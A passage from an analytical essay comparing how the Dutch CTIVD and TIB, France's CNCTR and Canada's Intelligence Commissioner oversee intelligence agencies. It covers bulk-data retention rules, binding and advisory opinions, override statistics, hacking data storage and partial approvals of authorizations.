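The 18-month limit still applies to datasets obtained with special powers such as hacking, but an agency can now ask the minister to let it keep a dataset for another year. It must show that this is necessary and proportionate, and that no less intrusive alternative would do. The minister must inform the CTIVD of each approval or refusal, and of each dataset destroyed because its time limit has expired. If the CTIVD finds an extension unlawful, it can order the agency to stop using the dataset, destroy it, or both.

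The CTIVD began binding supervision of these extensions a few months before the law provided for it, under an agreement with the ministers that had no basis in statute. The ministers thus accepted the CTIVD's judgement as binding when they could still legally have treated it as advice. The defence minister wrote to the Senate about the agreement on 15 January 2024 (Eerste Kamer, *beslisnota(s) bij brief over toepassing regeling met CTIVD inzake bulkdatasets*, 2024).

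The new power does not cover datasets that the agencies buy or get from informants, including the passenger data in the 2020 dispute. These have no 18-month limit, and the agencies only have to assess periodically whether they need to delete them. The CTIVD also has no binding power when an agency wants to give a foreign service data from the exploratory phase of bulk interception. The agency must notify the CTIVD and wait five days before sharing the data, but the CTIVD can only advise the minister. In its letter attached to the *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet*, the CTIVD called the lack of a binding power here illogical and asked for one.

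### A power held in reserve

The CTIVD has issued no binding rulings under the temporary law, including on bulk datasets, although it has supervised extensions since the law took effect. It regards a binding ruling as a last resort and weighs the impact before issuing one.

The public figures on extensions are not detailed enough to show what effect the threat of a ruling has. The ministers give only a combined total of a few dozen submissions under the law, which includes both requests to the TIB and bulk datasets submitted to the CTIVD. They do not say how many extensions the agencies requested, how many the ministers refused or how many the CTIVD questioned. One would need those numbers to know whether the agencies destroy more data than they would under purely advisory supervision.

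The complaints department could not take decisions for part of 2025 after a member left, and it was back at full strength only late in the year. It received 69 complaints that year and did not take up 58 of them, mostly because they did not concern the agencies or because the complainant had not yet gone to the minister. It decided six, upholding three against the MIVD in full and three against the AIVD in part. Most complaints about the MIVD concerned slow security screening. The department therefore spends much of its time on matters that do not require its power to order an agency to destroy millions of people's data.

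### Did the new law undo the ruling?

The law did not change the result for the five datasets, because the agencies had destroyed them, apart from the data on people and organisations under investigation, more than a year before it took effect. It did change the result for similar datasets in the future. The complaints department had ordered destruction because the agencies had kept the data past 18 months without a lawful basis, and the minister can now provide that basis, one year at a time.

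The Council of State had advised the government to set a maximum on the yearly extensions in the bill. The CTIVD mentions no maximum in its description of the final rules, only a new judgement each time on whether another year is justified. The agency may never have to destroy a dataset because of its age alone if the dataset remains useful. Data on the people in it, most of whom are of no interest to the agencies, could then be stored for much longer than the 2022 ruling allowed.

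But the CTIVD had itself called the 18-month limit unworkable in 2019 and asked for separate rules on bulk data. It now considers the yearly decision better suited to the agencies' work than a fixed period, provided that it can intervene with binding force. The CTIVD had objected to the agencies escaping the limit by declaring irrelevant data relevant. Under the new law, an agency that wants to keep such data has to say so and justify it every year. I therefore think the law removed the deadline but kept the principle behind the ruling.

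The protection now depends on people noticing when a year is up, and the agencies have not been good at this. In *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026), adopted on 11 June 2026, the CTIVD's oversight department found the legal safeguards adequate but their execution poor. Departments within the agencies followed different procedures, some of them unlawful, and did not keep adequate track of when each dataset's review period ended. The agencies had also failed to recognise some collections as bulk datasets. If an agency overlooks a dataset, it won't ask for an extension, so the CTIVD has no request to rule on. Bits of Freedom, which won the 2022 case, complained in *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven't gotten their processes* (2026) that the agencies were again keeping data for too long.

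The CTIVD made 13 recommendations, and the ministers replied on 1 July 2026. According to the Dutch government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026), they accepted most of them wholly or partly and rejected one, which asked for a way to decide when the agencies should assess the privacy impact of several datasets together. They also agreed with the CTIVD that the agencies had no legal basis for exempting certain large, mostly technical datasets from the bulk rules. They proposed to discuss with the CTIVD how to bridge the period until the new intelligence act, but did not promise to end the exemption.

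## France's CNCTR: advice that a court can turn into a stop

The Dutch ministers declined the CTIVD's advice on bulk datasets but obeyed its order. In France, prime ministers have followed every unfavourable opinion of the CNCTR since it began work in October 2015. The commission has done the same job throughout, but for almost six years prime ministers could legally overrule it, until a law of July 2021 made its opinions nearly binding.

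Much of what the public can learn about this comes from one book. For its tenth anniversary, the CNCTR (2025) collected testimony from people who wrote the 2015 intelligence law, run the agencies or have led the commission, most of whom have reasons to think well of the system. The book also includes critics, such as Jean-Marie Delarue, who headed the commission's predecessor and turned down a seat on the new body.

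### From the service to the prime minister

Suppose the DGSI, the French domestic intelligence service, wants to tap the phone of the engineer suspected of passing designs to a foreign state. An officer writes a request that names her, the technique, the reasons and one of the seven purposes the law allows, in this case preventing foreign interference. The request goes up through the service to the interior minister. If the minister supports the request, it goes to the GIC, an office under the prime minister that processes all requests and carries out much of the surveillance. The CNCTR then gives its opinion, and the prime minister decides.

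The commission has nine members: two parliamentarians from the majority, two from the opposition, four senior judges and one technical expert. They check that the purpose is legal and that the intrusion is proportionate. If the DGSI wanted to hack the engineer's laptop, it would also have to show that it could not get the information by a less intrusive legal method. No service may monitor lawyers, journalists, magistrates or members of parliament on account of their work.

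The Internal Security Code gives a single member 24 hours to respond and a panel 72 hours. If the deadline passes, the law treats the opinion as given and the prime minister may authorise the tap. Silence doesn't count as an unfavourable opinion, so it doesn't send the case to a court. Francis Delon, the commission's president until 2021, says it never missed a deadline in prior review.

The GIC gives a refusal practical effect because only it can require phone companies to hand over calls and data. The DGSI therefore can't tap the engineer's phone without the prime minister's knowledge. The GIC also stops surveillance that goes beyond an authorisation and destroys data when its time limit expires. It has less control over microphones and hacking, which the services handle themselves.

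### How the advice got a court behind it

The CNCTR's predecessor, the CNCIS, dates from a 1991 law on phone tapping. The law provided only for later review, but successive prime ministers agreed to also ask for its opinion in advance. The CNCIS disclosed in its report for 2014 that it had twice reported taps as illegal and the prime minister of the day had them continue. Delarue calls the continued tapping a serious failing that could cast suspicion on the whole system of oversight.

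The 2015 law gave the new commission more leverage. A prime minister who authorised surveillance against its opinion had to give reasons, and the commission could challenge the authorisation before France's Council of State. Three of its nine members could bring a case. But in most cases, the surveillance could start while the judges were still considering the challenge.

The push for something stronger than advice came from three groups outside the commission: the digital rights association La Quadrature du Net, the non-profit internet provider French Data Network and a federation of similar providers. They challenged the decrees that put the 2015 law into effect, and the dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in *La Quadrature du Net* on 6 October 2020. The court accepted that national security can justify access to communications data (who contacted whom, when and from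 where), but only under conditions, including prior review that ends in a binding decision. In the CNCTR volume, Bertrand Warusfel, a law professor at Paris 8 University, interprets the ruling as indirect approval of the French commission, with the single reservation that its advice was not binding.

In *French Data Network*, decided on 21 April 2021, the Council of State applied the European ruling and found the French procedure partly unlawful, because the prime minister could authorise surveillance against the commission's opinion. The European ruling concerned communications data, but Parliament's law of 30 July 2021 also changed the procedure for phone taps, microphones and hacking.

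The commission must now refer any override to a special panel of the Council of State, whose members have access to defence secrets. The panel has 24 hours to rule. Until it does, the surveillance can't begin unless the prime minister gives a proper justification for urgency and orders it to start immediately. According to Béatrice Guillaumin, who teaches law at Paris 1 University, the prime minister can never use that exception for algorithms that scan communications data for signs of a threat. For hacking and for bugging certain private places, the prime minister can use it only for some of the legal purposes.

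The Délégation parlementaire au renseignement (2026), parliament's intelligence oversight delegation, describes the rule without mentioning the exception, which makes the stop sound more absolute than it is. Still, the exception is fairly narrow. The commission gives its opinion first even in urgent cases, and it keeps someone on duty around the clock to do so. The government's 2015 bill would have let services facing an "operational urgency" start surveillance without telling the commission beforehand, but the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck out that provision as a manifestly disproportionate intrusion on privacy.

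Delon describes the result as "a sort of" binding opinion. The commission can delay the prime minister for about a day, and the court decides whether to make the stop permanent. The TIB's refusals, by contrast, are final in most investigations because nobody can appeal them.

### No overrides before or after 2021

| Period | Force of an unfavourable opinion | Known overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2015, under the CNCIS | Advice, with no procedure for the commission to take the case to court | Two |
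| October 2015 to July 2021 | Advice, but the prime minister must give reasons and the commission may go to court | None |
| Since July 2021 | Automatic referral to court, with the surveillance on hold except in urgent cases | None by November 2025 |

The evidence for the last row is indirect but good. The CNCTR must now refer any override of its advice to the special panel. Nathalie Escaut, who presides over the panel, writes that the CNCTR had never brought a case to it. By then the CNCTR had issued more than 7,000 unfavourable opinions.

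The CNCTR's right to go to court, which the CNCIS did not have, may explain why prime ministers have followed its opinions. Delon says he openly told the prime minister and his staff that he would use it if necessary. He had seen earlier overrides undermine the CNCIS's credibility with the services, and he was determined to keep that from happening to the CNCTR. Philippe Bas, who steered the 2015 law through the Senate, had expected prime ministers to generally follow the opinions, as they had under the CNCIS, and thought the prospect of effective review by the Council of State gave them a further reason to do so.

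But overrides were rare even when the opinions were purely advisory. The CNCIS advised against fewer than 2% of requests, and two overrides in 24 years are too few for a firm comparison with the period after 2015. Publicity may also have deterred later overrides, since the earlier two had only recently become public when the new commission started. The threat of litigation is a plausible reason for the absence of overrides after 2015, but nobody can separate its effect from a prime minister's ordinary reluctance to sign something that an independent body has called illegal.

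The 2021 reform can't have reduced overrides of the CNCTR's advice, because there were none to reduce. Its value is that it would constrain a future prime minister who was less inclined to follow that advice.

The absence of overrides also doesn't mean that the commission won every argument. Pascal Chauve, who has run the GIC since 2016, describes continuing discussions between the prime minister's staff and the commission about how general principles apply to particular cases. The prime minister also sends the commission formal questions on points of law. If the commission changes its mind during such an exchange, it gives a favourable opinion and there is nothing to override. Because no dispute has reached the judges, they have never ruled on whether an unfavourable opinion was right, whereas the TIB has had one such test and lost.

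### Ten years of unfavourable opinions

The CNCTR gives these figures for its first ten full years:

| Year | Unfavourable opinions | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,330 | 2.0% |
| 2017 | 911 | 1.3% |
| 2018 | 622 | 0.8% |
| 2019 | 538 | 0.7% |
| 2020 | 340 | 0.4% |
| 2021 | 635 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 974 | 1.1% |
| 2023 | 775 | 0.8% |
| 2024 | 803 | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 447 | 0.4% |

Together they make 7,375 unfavourable opinions on 835,744 requests, or 0.9%. The percentages fit the totals that Vincent Mazauric, president since March 2025, gave separately: a little under 70,000 opinions in the CNCTR's first year, almost 99,000 in 2024, and 735,000 from its creation to the end of 2024. Subtracting 735,000 from 835,744 leaves about 100,000 requests for 2025, and 447 is 0.4% of those.

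Each request covers one technique, so a phone tap on the engineer, a tracker on her car and a list of her past calls count as three requests. The services monitored an estimated 24,308 people in 2024, or about four requests per person. The technique they use most is access to past communications data, such as lists of calls, which is less intrusive than most of the others. Because these requests make up a large share of the total, the commission's overall objection rate is a poor guide to how often it objects to more intrusive techniques, such as a hidden microphone in a bedroom.

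Unfavourable opinions fell by three quarters between 2016 and 2020, nearly tripled by 2022, and then fell by more than half by 2025. An explanation for the first drop may not apply to the second.

### Why the commission objects less often

The first drop seems to reflect learning by the services. In 2015 most techniques had no legal framework, and services had never had to justify them to an outsider. Delon says the commission explained its unfavourable opinions and encouraged services not to submit requests it considered illegal. The GIC later compiled points of doctrine in a guide, which the prime minister sent to all services.

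The territorial intelligence service and the gendarmerie, a military police force, had hoped to use the new powers against radicalisation, their priority at the time. According to Chauve, they found early on that they couldn't, because the law allows such surveillance only to prevent terrorism. A service that has learned this stops asking, so the surveillance doesn't happen and no refusal appears in the statistics.

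The same can happen with protest movements. The law allows surveillance to prevent collective violence that could seriously threaten public peace, and the commission considers this its most delicate subject. It excludes nonviolent civil disobedience and won't accept political or trade union beliefs as a reason for surveillance. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 94* (2025), the minutes of a closed hearing before two committees, Mazauric said that graffiti, for example, isn't violence in itself.

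Services also began to filter their own requests. Nicolas Lerner, head of the foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, attributes its very low rate of unfavourable opinions to compulsory training for staff who request techniques. Chauve recalls that in the early months, some investigators heard nothing about their requests because a manager had blocked them, fearing that an unfavourable opinion would discredit the unit. This was an effect of the commission, but managers who fear unfavourable opinions may block lawful requests along with unlawful ones.

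Unfavourable opinions are also rare because the commission can ask for more information about an unclear request before it gives an opinion. Delarue says that the CNCIS preferred asking for explanations to giving a clearly unfavourable opinion. If the DGSI forgets to mention the engineer's husband and adds him after a question, the commission can give a favourable opinion, and no objection appears in the statistics. The TIB would count the same omission as a refusal if it ruled before the agency corrected it. The French rate is therefore probably more comparable to the TIB's final refusal rate of 1.3% than to its initial rate of 4.5%.

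None of this explains why unfavourable opinions nearly tripled between 2020 and 2022. The services may have made different kinds of requests, as threats changed and encryption pushed them towards more intrusive methods, or the commission may have become stricter. Serge Lasvignes succeeded Delon as its president in October 2021, but the number of unfavourable opinions had already started to rise that year, and Delon was president for most of it. The record after the 2021 reform counts against the worry that the commission would avoid objecting once its objections could lead to a court case. In 2022, the first full year under the new law, it objected more often than in any year since 2016.

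The drop in 2025 is harder to interpret. Lasvignes left in January of that year, an interim president served for two months, and Mazauric then took over. The number of requests did not fall. Softer review could explain the drop, but so could better requests or more questions. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing similar requests from 2022 and 2025, and the requests are secret.

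As further evidence of restraint, Mazauric told the committees that the number of techniques requested annually rose by 48% over ten years, while the number of people under surveillance rose by only 20%. He attributed this to general discipline and, he hoped, to the commission's moderating role. The comparison suggests restraint, but the count of people is an estimate with a 10% margin of error. The prime minister also limits surveillance by capping the number of simultaneous phone taps, although he has raised the cap about every two years, and a service can only listen to as many people as it has staff for.

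### What the critics dispute

In September 2025 the commission held a colloquium on its first decade, with a round table on whether its oversight had met expectations. Mazauric opened it with a journalist's 2016 comparison of the CNCTR to a neighbourhood policeman parachuted into a motorway interchange, and asked whether this had been true and whether it still was. He said the commission's inspections, which numbered nearly 1,000 by the end of 2024, had become deeper and more frequent, but that it had "only" 22 staff.

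Céline Berthon, who heads the DGSI, told the colloquium that oversight was an opportunity for her service as well as a constraint, because it gave intelligence work legitimacy and protected her officers from prosecution. Several other agency heads say much the same in the CNCTR volume. Before 2015, an officer who planted a microphone in France committed a crime, but an authorisation now makes the same act lawful. The services would benefit from this legal protection even if the commission hardly ever objected, so their satisfaction isn't good evidence of how strong its control is.

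Delarue objects to the design of the 2015 law. The 1991 law started from the secrecy of communications and allowed exceptions. In his view, the 2015 law starts from what surveillance requires and legalises it one technique at a time, so the law is always behind the technology. He also thinks the commission lost an important check on the services. For phone taps, the CNCIS could see from its own offices, in real time, what a service was doing with an authorisation. Services had to be careful about what they asked for because any misuse could come to light. This kind of monitoring was not possible for several of the techniques legalised in 2015.

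Warusfel is more positive. He considers the mechanism fully effective since the 2021 reform for the techniques it covers. But he finds the legal definitions of collective violence and organised crime too loose, and thinks the commission will probably have to interpret them more strictly. He also wants the commission to see what French services receive from foreign ones.

That gap could make an unfavourable opinion ineffective. If the prime minister refuses a tap on the engineer, a foreign service might intercept her calls and pass them on, and the law bars the commission from examining material supplied by foreign services. Delon told members of parliament in an earlier inquiry that he had nothing to suggest French services did this, but he could hardly have known, because the commission may not see such material. The commission has repeatedly asked for a legal framework for these exchanges,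 but there is still none. The usual objections are that foreign partners expect their intelligence to go no further, and that the commission would end up reviewing the intelligence that services produce rather than how they collect it. Guillaumin finds these arguments unconvincing and believes the lack of rules probably conflicts with the case law of the European Court of Human Rights.

### Inspections, complaints and a quiet court

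Prior review deals with what a service says it will do, so the commission also carries out 120 to 130 inspections a year to check what the service did. Inspectors go through the file on a particular person, or check whether a service respected the time limits for collecting and keeping data and whether what it wrote down relates to the authorised purpose. They also examine international surveillance and visit regional offices.

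If the commission finds something unlawful, it can recommend that the service stop and destroy the data. If the service doesn't follow the recommendation, the commission can go to the Council of State, but it has never done so. This may be because services comply whenever the commission asks, or because the commission settles for less than it could win in court. The ten-year key figures count inspections but not irregularities, deletions or recommendations followed, so they don't show which explanation is right. Mazauric told the committees in the Assemblée nationale that services make mistakes and sometimes act in ways that deserve criticism, and that the commission's work is to point out what is illegal and have it corrected.

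Anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance can also complain to the commission, which received nearly 90 complaints in 2024. The commission checks, but tells the person only that it has done so. The person can take the matter to the Council of State's special panel with a simple letter, without a lawyer. The panel can annul an authorisation, order the destruction of data and award compensation.

The panel has never had reason to do any of this in a case about surveillance techniques. Escaut counts 106 decisions on them up to 18 November 2025, eight of them in urgent proceedings, and no finding of illegality. Guillaumin counts only 59 by the end of 2025, but Escaut is probably the better authority on her own panel's cases. The lack of findings is only limited reassurance, because most of the complainants seem not to have been under surveillance. According to a 2020 parliamentary report that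 Guillaumin cites in the CNCTR volume, a service had used a surveillance technique in only one of the cases decided by then.

France doesn't notify people after surveillance ends, so those with the best grounds for complaint are unlikely to know they have them. Those who do sue can't see the government's evidence. Escaut thinks the procedure is now beyond criticism, because the Constitutional Council approved it in 2015 and the European Court of Human Rights did so in December 2024. Warusfel disagrees about the European ruling. He says the court looked at the French remedies only to decide whether the applicants should have used them first. He thinks the panel has not yet proved that it is effective.

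### The hacked data outside the commission's reach

Since 1960, recordings of phone taps have gone to the GIC, which keeps them separate from the services that asked for the taps. The GIC has installed its networks in the commission's offices, so inspectors can open the results of a tap there. After the 2015 law, the GIC also began to bring in data from location trackers, then from microphones, and then from cameras.

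In March 2016, however, the prime minister's office consulted the commission and then exempted the two largest services, the DGSI and the DGSE, allowing them to store the data from their own trackers, microphones, cameras and hacked devices. At the time, hacking was still a minor problem for oversight because these two services did most of it.

Encrypted messaging apps changed that by making phone taps less productive, so services turned to breaking into phones and computers to read messages there. The Délégation parlementaire au renseignement reports that the CNCTR gave 2,418 opinions on hacking requests in 2020 and 5,715 in 2024, a 136% increase. Not every approved request leads to a successful hack. While a tap on the engineer's phone captures what she says after the tap begins, a copy of her hard disk may hold years of letters, photographs and medical records, most of them unrelated to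 any foreign state.

Inspectors are supposed to ask whether a service should have collected such material, whether it may keep it and whether its analysis stays within the authorised purpose. But the services that did the hacking hold the data, which is large in volume and varied. Mazauric told the committees that this wasn't illegal but was becoming a real difficulty, and that if nothing changed, the commission would soon be unable to provide the guarantee expected of it by law. Hacking, the technique for which review after the fact matters most, is therefore among the hardest for the commission to inspect.

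The CNCTR could not order the services to move the data. Lasvignes argued for central storage while he was its president, and in late 2023, more than seven years after the exemption, he got the President of the Republic to agree. When Mazauric spoke in September 2025, the hacked data was still scattered across the services. Chauve writes that the GIC's work is now gradually removing the exemption and that both large services are willing to take part.

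Prime ministers have accepted the commission's advice on individual targets thousands of times, usually within days. The government took years to agree to its advice to store hacked data centrally, and longer to carry it out. Following an unfavourable opinion on a target means giving up one operation, and since 2021 a court can block that operation if the prime minister rejects the opinion. Central storage requires new computer systems and reduces the services' control over their own material, and no court would have ruled on the government's refusal.

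## Canada's Intelligence Commissioner: a binding power over a few broad authorizations

Unlike the CNCTR, Canada's Intelligence Commissioner never rules on a particular target, but he can stop an agency from carrying out a whole category of activity. He made 14 decisions in 2025, while the Dutch TIB makes that many in less than a working day.

Parliament created the post in 2019. The commissioner must be a retired superior court judge and works part-time. Simon Noël, formerly of the Federal Court, has held the post since October 2022. The Office of the Intelligence Commissioner has a budget of about C$2.6 million for 2025–26, according to its *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026).

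The Commissioner reviews permissions for two agencies. The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) collects foreign intelligence from the internet and telephone networks and protects computer systems against hackers. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) investigates threats such as espionage and terrorism.

### What reaches the commissioner

Suppose the engineer suspected of passing designs to a foreign state lives in Canada. If CSIS wants to tap her phone, it asks the Federal Court for a warrant, and the commissioner has no part in it. CSE may not direct its activities at her, because the law forbids it to target Canadians or anyone in Canada. But it may monitor the foreign official who receives the designs, and it will pick up her emails to him. It may keep those emails only if they are "essential" to international affairs, defence or security. The commissioner reviews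 the general authorization for this kind of collection, but not CSE's choice of the official as a target.

CSE needs the Commissioner's approval for foreign intelligence and cybersecurity work that could break Canadian law or intrude on Canadians' privacy. CSIS needs it for the categories of Canadian datasets it may collect, for keeping datasets about foreigners, and for searching a dataset in an emergency. CSIS also needs it for the kinds of crime its officers and informants may commit, for example to keep their cover in a violent group.

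The agency applies to its minister, the defence minister for CSE and the public safety minister for CSIS, except that the director of CSIS decides on foreign datasets. If satisfied, the minister signs an authorization and gives reasons. The commissioner receives those reasons and all the information the minister had when deciding, except Cabinet confidences, which are papers that would reveal ministers' collective deliberations. The commissioner has 30 days to decide, and the authorization has no force until he approves it. Most authorizations then last up to a year.

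Noël can also decide faster. In 2024 some organisations outside the federal government found malicious activity on important computer systems and asked CSE for help. Noël approved the authorization for that help the day after he received it and wrote his reasons later.

### Reviewing the minister's reasons

Before signing, the minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that each activity is reasonable and proportionate. The commissioner then decides whether the minister's conclusion is reasonable, using the standard that Canadian courts apply when they review officials' decisions. A reasonable decision is justified, transparent and intelligible, and fits the facts and the law. According to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2024 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2025), he focuses on the decision maker's reasons rather than on his own interpretation of the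 law and the facts.

If CSE wanted to copy a large file of phone records to test new software, the commissioner would ask whether the minister knew what was in the file, weighed the privacy of the Canadians in it, and gave reasons that the statute allows. If so, he would have to approve the request, even if he would have weighed privacy differently himself. He would have to refuse if the reasons had a serious gap, even if a better-argued request for the same file would have succeeded. A reviewer who decided the matter afresh would instead ask whether the software was worth the intrusion, and could refuse however well the minister had argued. The TIB does something close to this when it applies its proportionality test.

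But a minister can't fix every problem with an authorization by giving better reasons. In April 2023 Noël struck out one class of CSE activities because the statute gave the minister no power to authorize it.

That was a partial approval, in which the commissioner approves some activities and rejects others. The statute provides only that he "must approve" or "must not approve" an authorization, but commissioners established in their own decisions that they could divide one. For foreign datasets, the law also lets him attach a condition.

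### Ten cuts in 58 decisions

The office's five-year overview gives these totals for both agencies:

| Year | Decisions | Approved in full | Approved in part | Approved with a condition | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 13 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 13 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2025 | 14 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In ten of the 58 decisions (17%), the agency got less than the minister had authorized, but the commissioner rejected only one authorization outright. Five of the ten were in 2023, Noël's first full year. In the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's report for that year, he wrote that the proposed activities had been too broad. The agencies may since have learned what he will not approve, as the French services seem to have done with the CNCTR. But with so few decisions, two or three difficult files could produce the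 same pattern.

In its annual report for the fiscal year 2024–25, CSE wrote that it had submitted eight authorizations and that "all were approved", although Noël had struck out part of an authorization on 4 April 2024. *Intelligence Commissioner's 2024 annual report* (2025), a post on the Canadian signals intelligence blog Lux Ex Umbra, suggests that CSE may have counted by date of submission, which would exclude that authorization because it reached the commissioner in March, before the fiscal year began.

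### The clause that kept coming back

The part the Intelligence Commissioner struck out in April 2024 belonged to a longer dispute. The CSE Act's list of what a foreign intelligence authorization may permit ends with a catch-all for any other activity that is reasonable and reasonably necessary to support the rest. CSE wanted some version of this flexibility in its authorizations.

In April 2023 the minister authorized CSE to facilitate activities under any other valid ministerial authorization. Noël, the intelligence commissioner, found this too broad to fit any activity listed in the act. Two more authorizations that year copied the act's catch-all clause and added that CSE would notify the minister if it did something the authorization hadn't described. Noël struck that clause from both. The minister would have learned about such an activity only after CSE had carried it out, and Noël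 could not have approved an activity that nobody had described to him.

The minister tried again in March 2024, this time giving research and development as an example of what the clause covered. For this research CSE wanted to acquire a certain kind of material, which the government has blacked out in the published text. Noël approved the rest of the authorization and explained his objections to the clause in the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *Decision and Reasons in Relation to a Foreign Intelligence Authorization* (2024):

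- The papers contradicted each other about information on Canadians. The minister wrote that CSE would delete it unless it was essential, but other passages implied that CSE needed the material intact.
- CSE's test of what is essential asks whether the information is needed to understand or provide foreign intelligence. Nobody had explained how material acquired for research could pass it.
- Research was only an example, so the minister could not have known what else he was authorizing.
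- The minister had not analysed proportionality. He had not considered whether CSE could choose material with fewer Canadians in it, and the wording could even have allowed it to acquire material that was entirely about Canadians.

Noël did not rule out the research. He wrote that even material containing a large volume of private information about Canadians could be proportionate if the minister justified it properly.

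When the authorization came up for renewal in 2025, CSE left the clause out, according to *What the overseer saw* (2026), a post on Lux Ex Umbra. A different authorization that year contained a new power to carry out one specific supporting activity, and Noël approved it. The post suggests that CSE had moved the refused work to this authorization, but the redactions make that impossible to confirm. Some of the papers also implied that CSE could use its supporting activities to help operations under other authorizations. Noël held that the authorization did not permit this and could not lawfully have done so.

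If the post is right, the refusal delayed the work by about a year and replaced an open-ended clause with a named activity. CSE may have collected the same amount of data for that activity either way. But under the original clause, it could have started other kinds of supporting work without anyone outside the agency considering them first.

### Crimes that CSIS may commit

The only cut in 2025 was to CSIS's authorization for otherwise criminal acts, which contained eight classes of acts that Noël had approved before and one new one. The minister cannot authorize some acts, including causing bodily harm, detaining someone and obstructing justice.

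Noël refused the new class and approved the other eight. The published decision doesn't reveal what the new class covered. According to *What the overseer saw*, Noël was concerned that some of the acts, taken far enough, could amount to bodily harm or perverting the course of justice. The minister had repeated the statutory limits without explaining how they applied to these acts, so an officer reading the definition could not be sure which acts it included. He had also ignored the possible effects on universities, the press and democratic institutions.

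The papers in the same file also included a new reading of the CSIS Act, which the minister had not addressed. Under it, officers might be allowed to infringe rights in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms if a court would accept the infringement as a justified limit. Noël struck nothing out over this issue, but he approved the eight classes on the understanding that they permit no infringement of Charter rights, justifiable or not.

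The Office of the Intelligence Commissioner lists only one decision on such acts in 2025, so CSIS did not get the new class approved on a second attempt that year. The acts remained crimes for CSIS officers unless one of the eight older classes already covered them. This effect is firmer than the one-year delay in CSE's research, although CSIS can still submit a better-argued request.

### A refusal that CSE worked around

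An agency can also decide that it does not need an authorization. In 2022 Noël's predecessor, Jean-Pierre Plouffe, removed an activity from the authorization for protecting federal computer networks because it fell outside what the act allowed. CSE went ahead with the activity anyway because it believed the activity did not require one.

The dispute was about publicly available information, according to *Intelligence Commissioner’s 2024 annual report*, which reconstructs it from the redacted decisions. CSE may acquire such information without an authorization only if it contains nothing in which Canadians reasonably expect privacy. CSE seems to have thought it sufficient that the risk of acquiring private information was small and that it would remove any it found. Noël disagreed in 2024, and NSIRA, which reviews the agencies' work afterwards, shared his reading of the law. But he acknowledged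 he had no jurisdiction over an activity for which CSE was not seeking authorization. Both he and CSE favoured amending the act.

The refusal was binding, and CSE did not formally defy it. The refusal took away the minister's permission, but CSE had concluded that it did not need that permission. The TIB faces this problem less when it refuses a phone tap, because nobody can plausibly argue that tapping a phone needs no permission.

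### Remarks and the next year's request

The commissioner also attaches "remarks" to his decisions, about matters that worry him but do not make the minister's reasons unreasonable. He made 31 in 2024 and 33 in 2025. The agencies may lawfully ignore this advice, but most authorizations come back for renewal within a year, and he can then consider how the minister responded when deciding whether to approve the new request.

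In one series of remarks, the Commissioner asked that applications reflect what CSE actually does. CSE used to tell the minister that it "may" incidentally acquire information about Canadians, but in a 2025 application it wrote that it "will". The change made the minister better informed without reducing what CSE collects.

In another remark, Noël asked CSE to tell users of federal computer systems that it could collect their personal information for cybersecurity. By 2025 CSE had rewritten its own login notice and recommended that other departments review theirs. It made a similar recommendation to the non-federal organisations it protects, though it cannot compel them to follow it. CSE had not gone beyond assessing whether it was feasible to notify members of the public who email a department.

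Some remarks get no answer. In 2023 Noël pointed out that the minister decides whether CSE may use intercepted conversations between lawyers and their clients, although the minister also wants the intelligence and is not an independent judge. A year later he had seen no sign that CSE or the minister had considered the problem, and he raised it again. The annual reports give examples of how the agencies responded to remarks but no overall count, so readers cannot calculate an acceptance rate.

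A condition on an approval is harder to ignore. CSIS once found that it had kept working documents from its evaluation of foreign datasets, some containing information about Canadians, past the legal deadline for deleting them. It deleted them and told the commissioner. When it asked in 2024 to keep a related dataset for five years, it left the incident out of the file. Noël noticed the connection and approved only one year. CSIS had to make a new request in 2025, which he approved after it supplied the missing information (Office of the Intelligence Commissioner, 2025).

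### Can a small office do this job?

Before the post existed, people worried that the commissioner would be a rubber stamp or would slow down urgent operations. Wesley Wark, who writes about Canadian national security, was somewhat sceptical himself, but in *The Intelligence Commissioner's lock and key* he now considers the office very valuable. He argues that it can manage with a small staff because it needs only the records the minister used and does not have to search an agency's files.

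The decisions give him some support. Noël found the contradictions in CSE's research request by reading the papers closely. An agency that leaves something out risks a refusal or a shorter permission, so it has to do most of the work of assembling the evidence.

But the caseload is small mainly because each authorization covers so much. *What the overseer saw* reports that three authorizations a year cover all of CSE's foreign intelligence collection that needs approval. One more covers its cybersecurity work on every federal network. Another covers the governments of Yukon, the Northwest Territories and Nunavut, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner (2025). A Dutch or French request is usually about a particular operation or technique, whereas a CSE authorization can cover a whole programme for a year.

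If CSE monitors a thousand foreign targets under one authorization, the commissioner reviews the rules for choosing targets but not the individual choices. CSE's own staff decide whether the official is a proper target and whether the engineer's emails to him are essential. A bad decision by staff could still harm the engineer even if the commissioner had approved every rule.

Because each authorization is broad, when the Commissioner strikes out a clause, CSE loses that authority for every operation under the authorization. One partial approval may limit an agency more than dozens of refused phone taps, so the number of clauses struck out is a poor measure of their effect.

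Wark's argument is weakest where practice differs from the documents the commissioner reviews. Between 2020 and 2023, CSE shared some information with foreign partners without first removing details about Canadians. Commissioners were approving its authorizations throughout, and Noël learned of the breach because CSE reported it to him in 2024. He also sees less than the minister does. He has no right to see Cabinet confidences, even when the minister relied on them, and in 2025 CSE based part of a request on a Federal Court ruling that he could not read until the court published it.

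Access to those documents would improve his review of the minister's reasons, but more staff reading the same papers would not have uncovered the sharing. Finding such breaches requires examining what the agencies did, which is NSIRA's job. NSIRA found that CSE had broken the ban on targeting Canadians when it analysed information from an electronic device, as The Canadian Press reported in *Cyberspy agency breached law by directing actions at Canadian* (2026).

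## Canada's NSIRA and the Federal Court: recommendations that reach a judge

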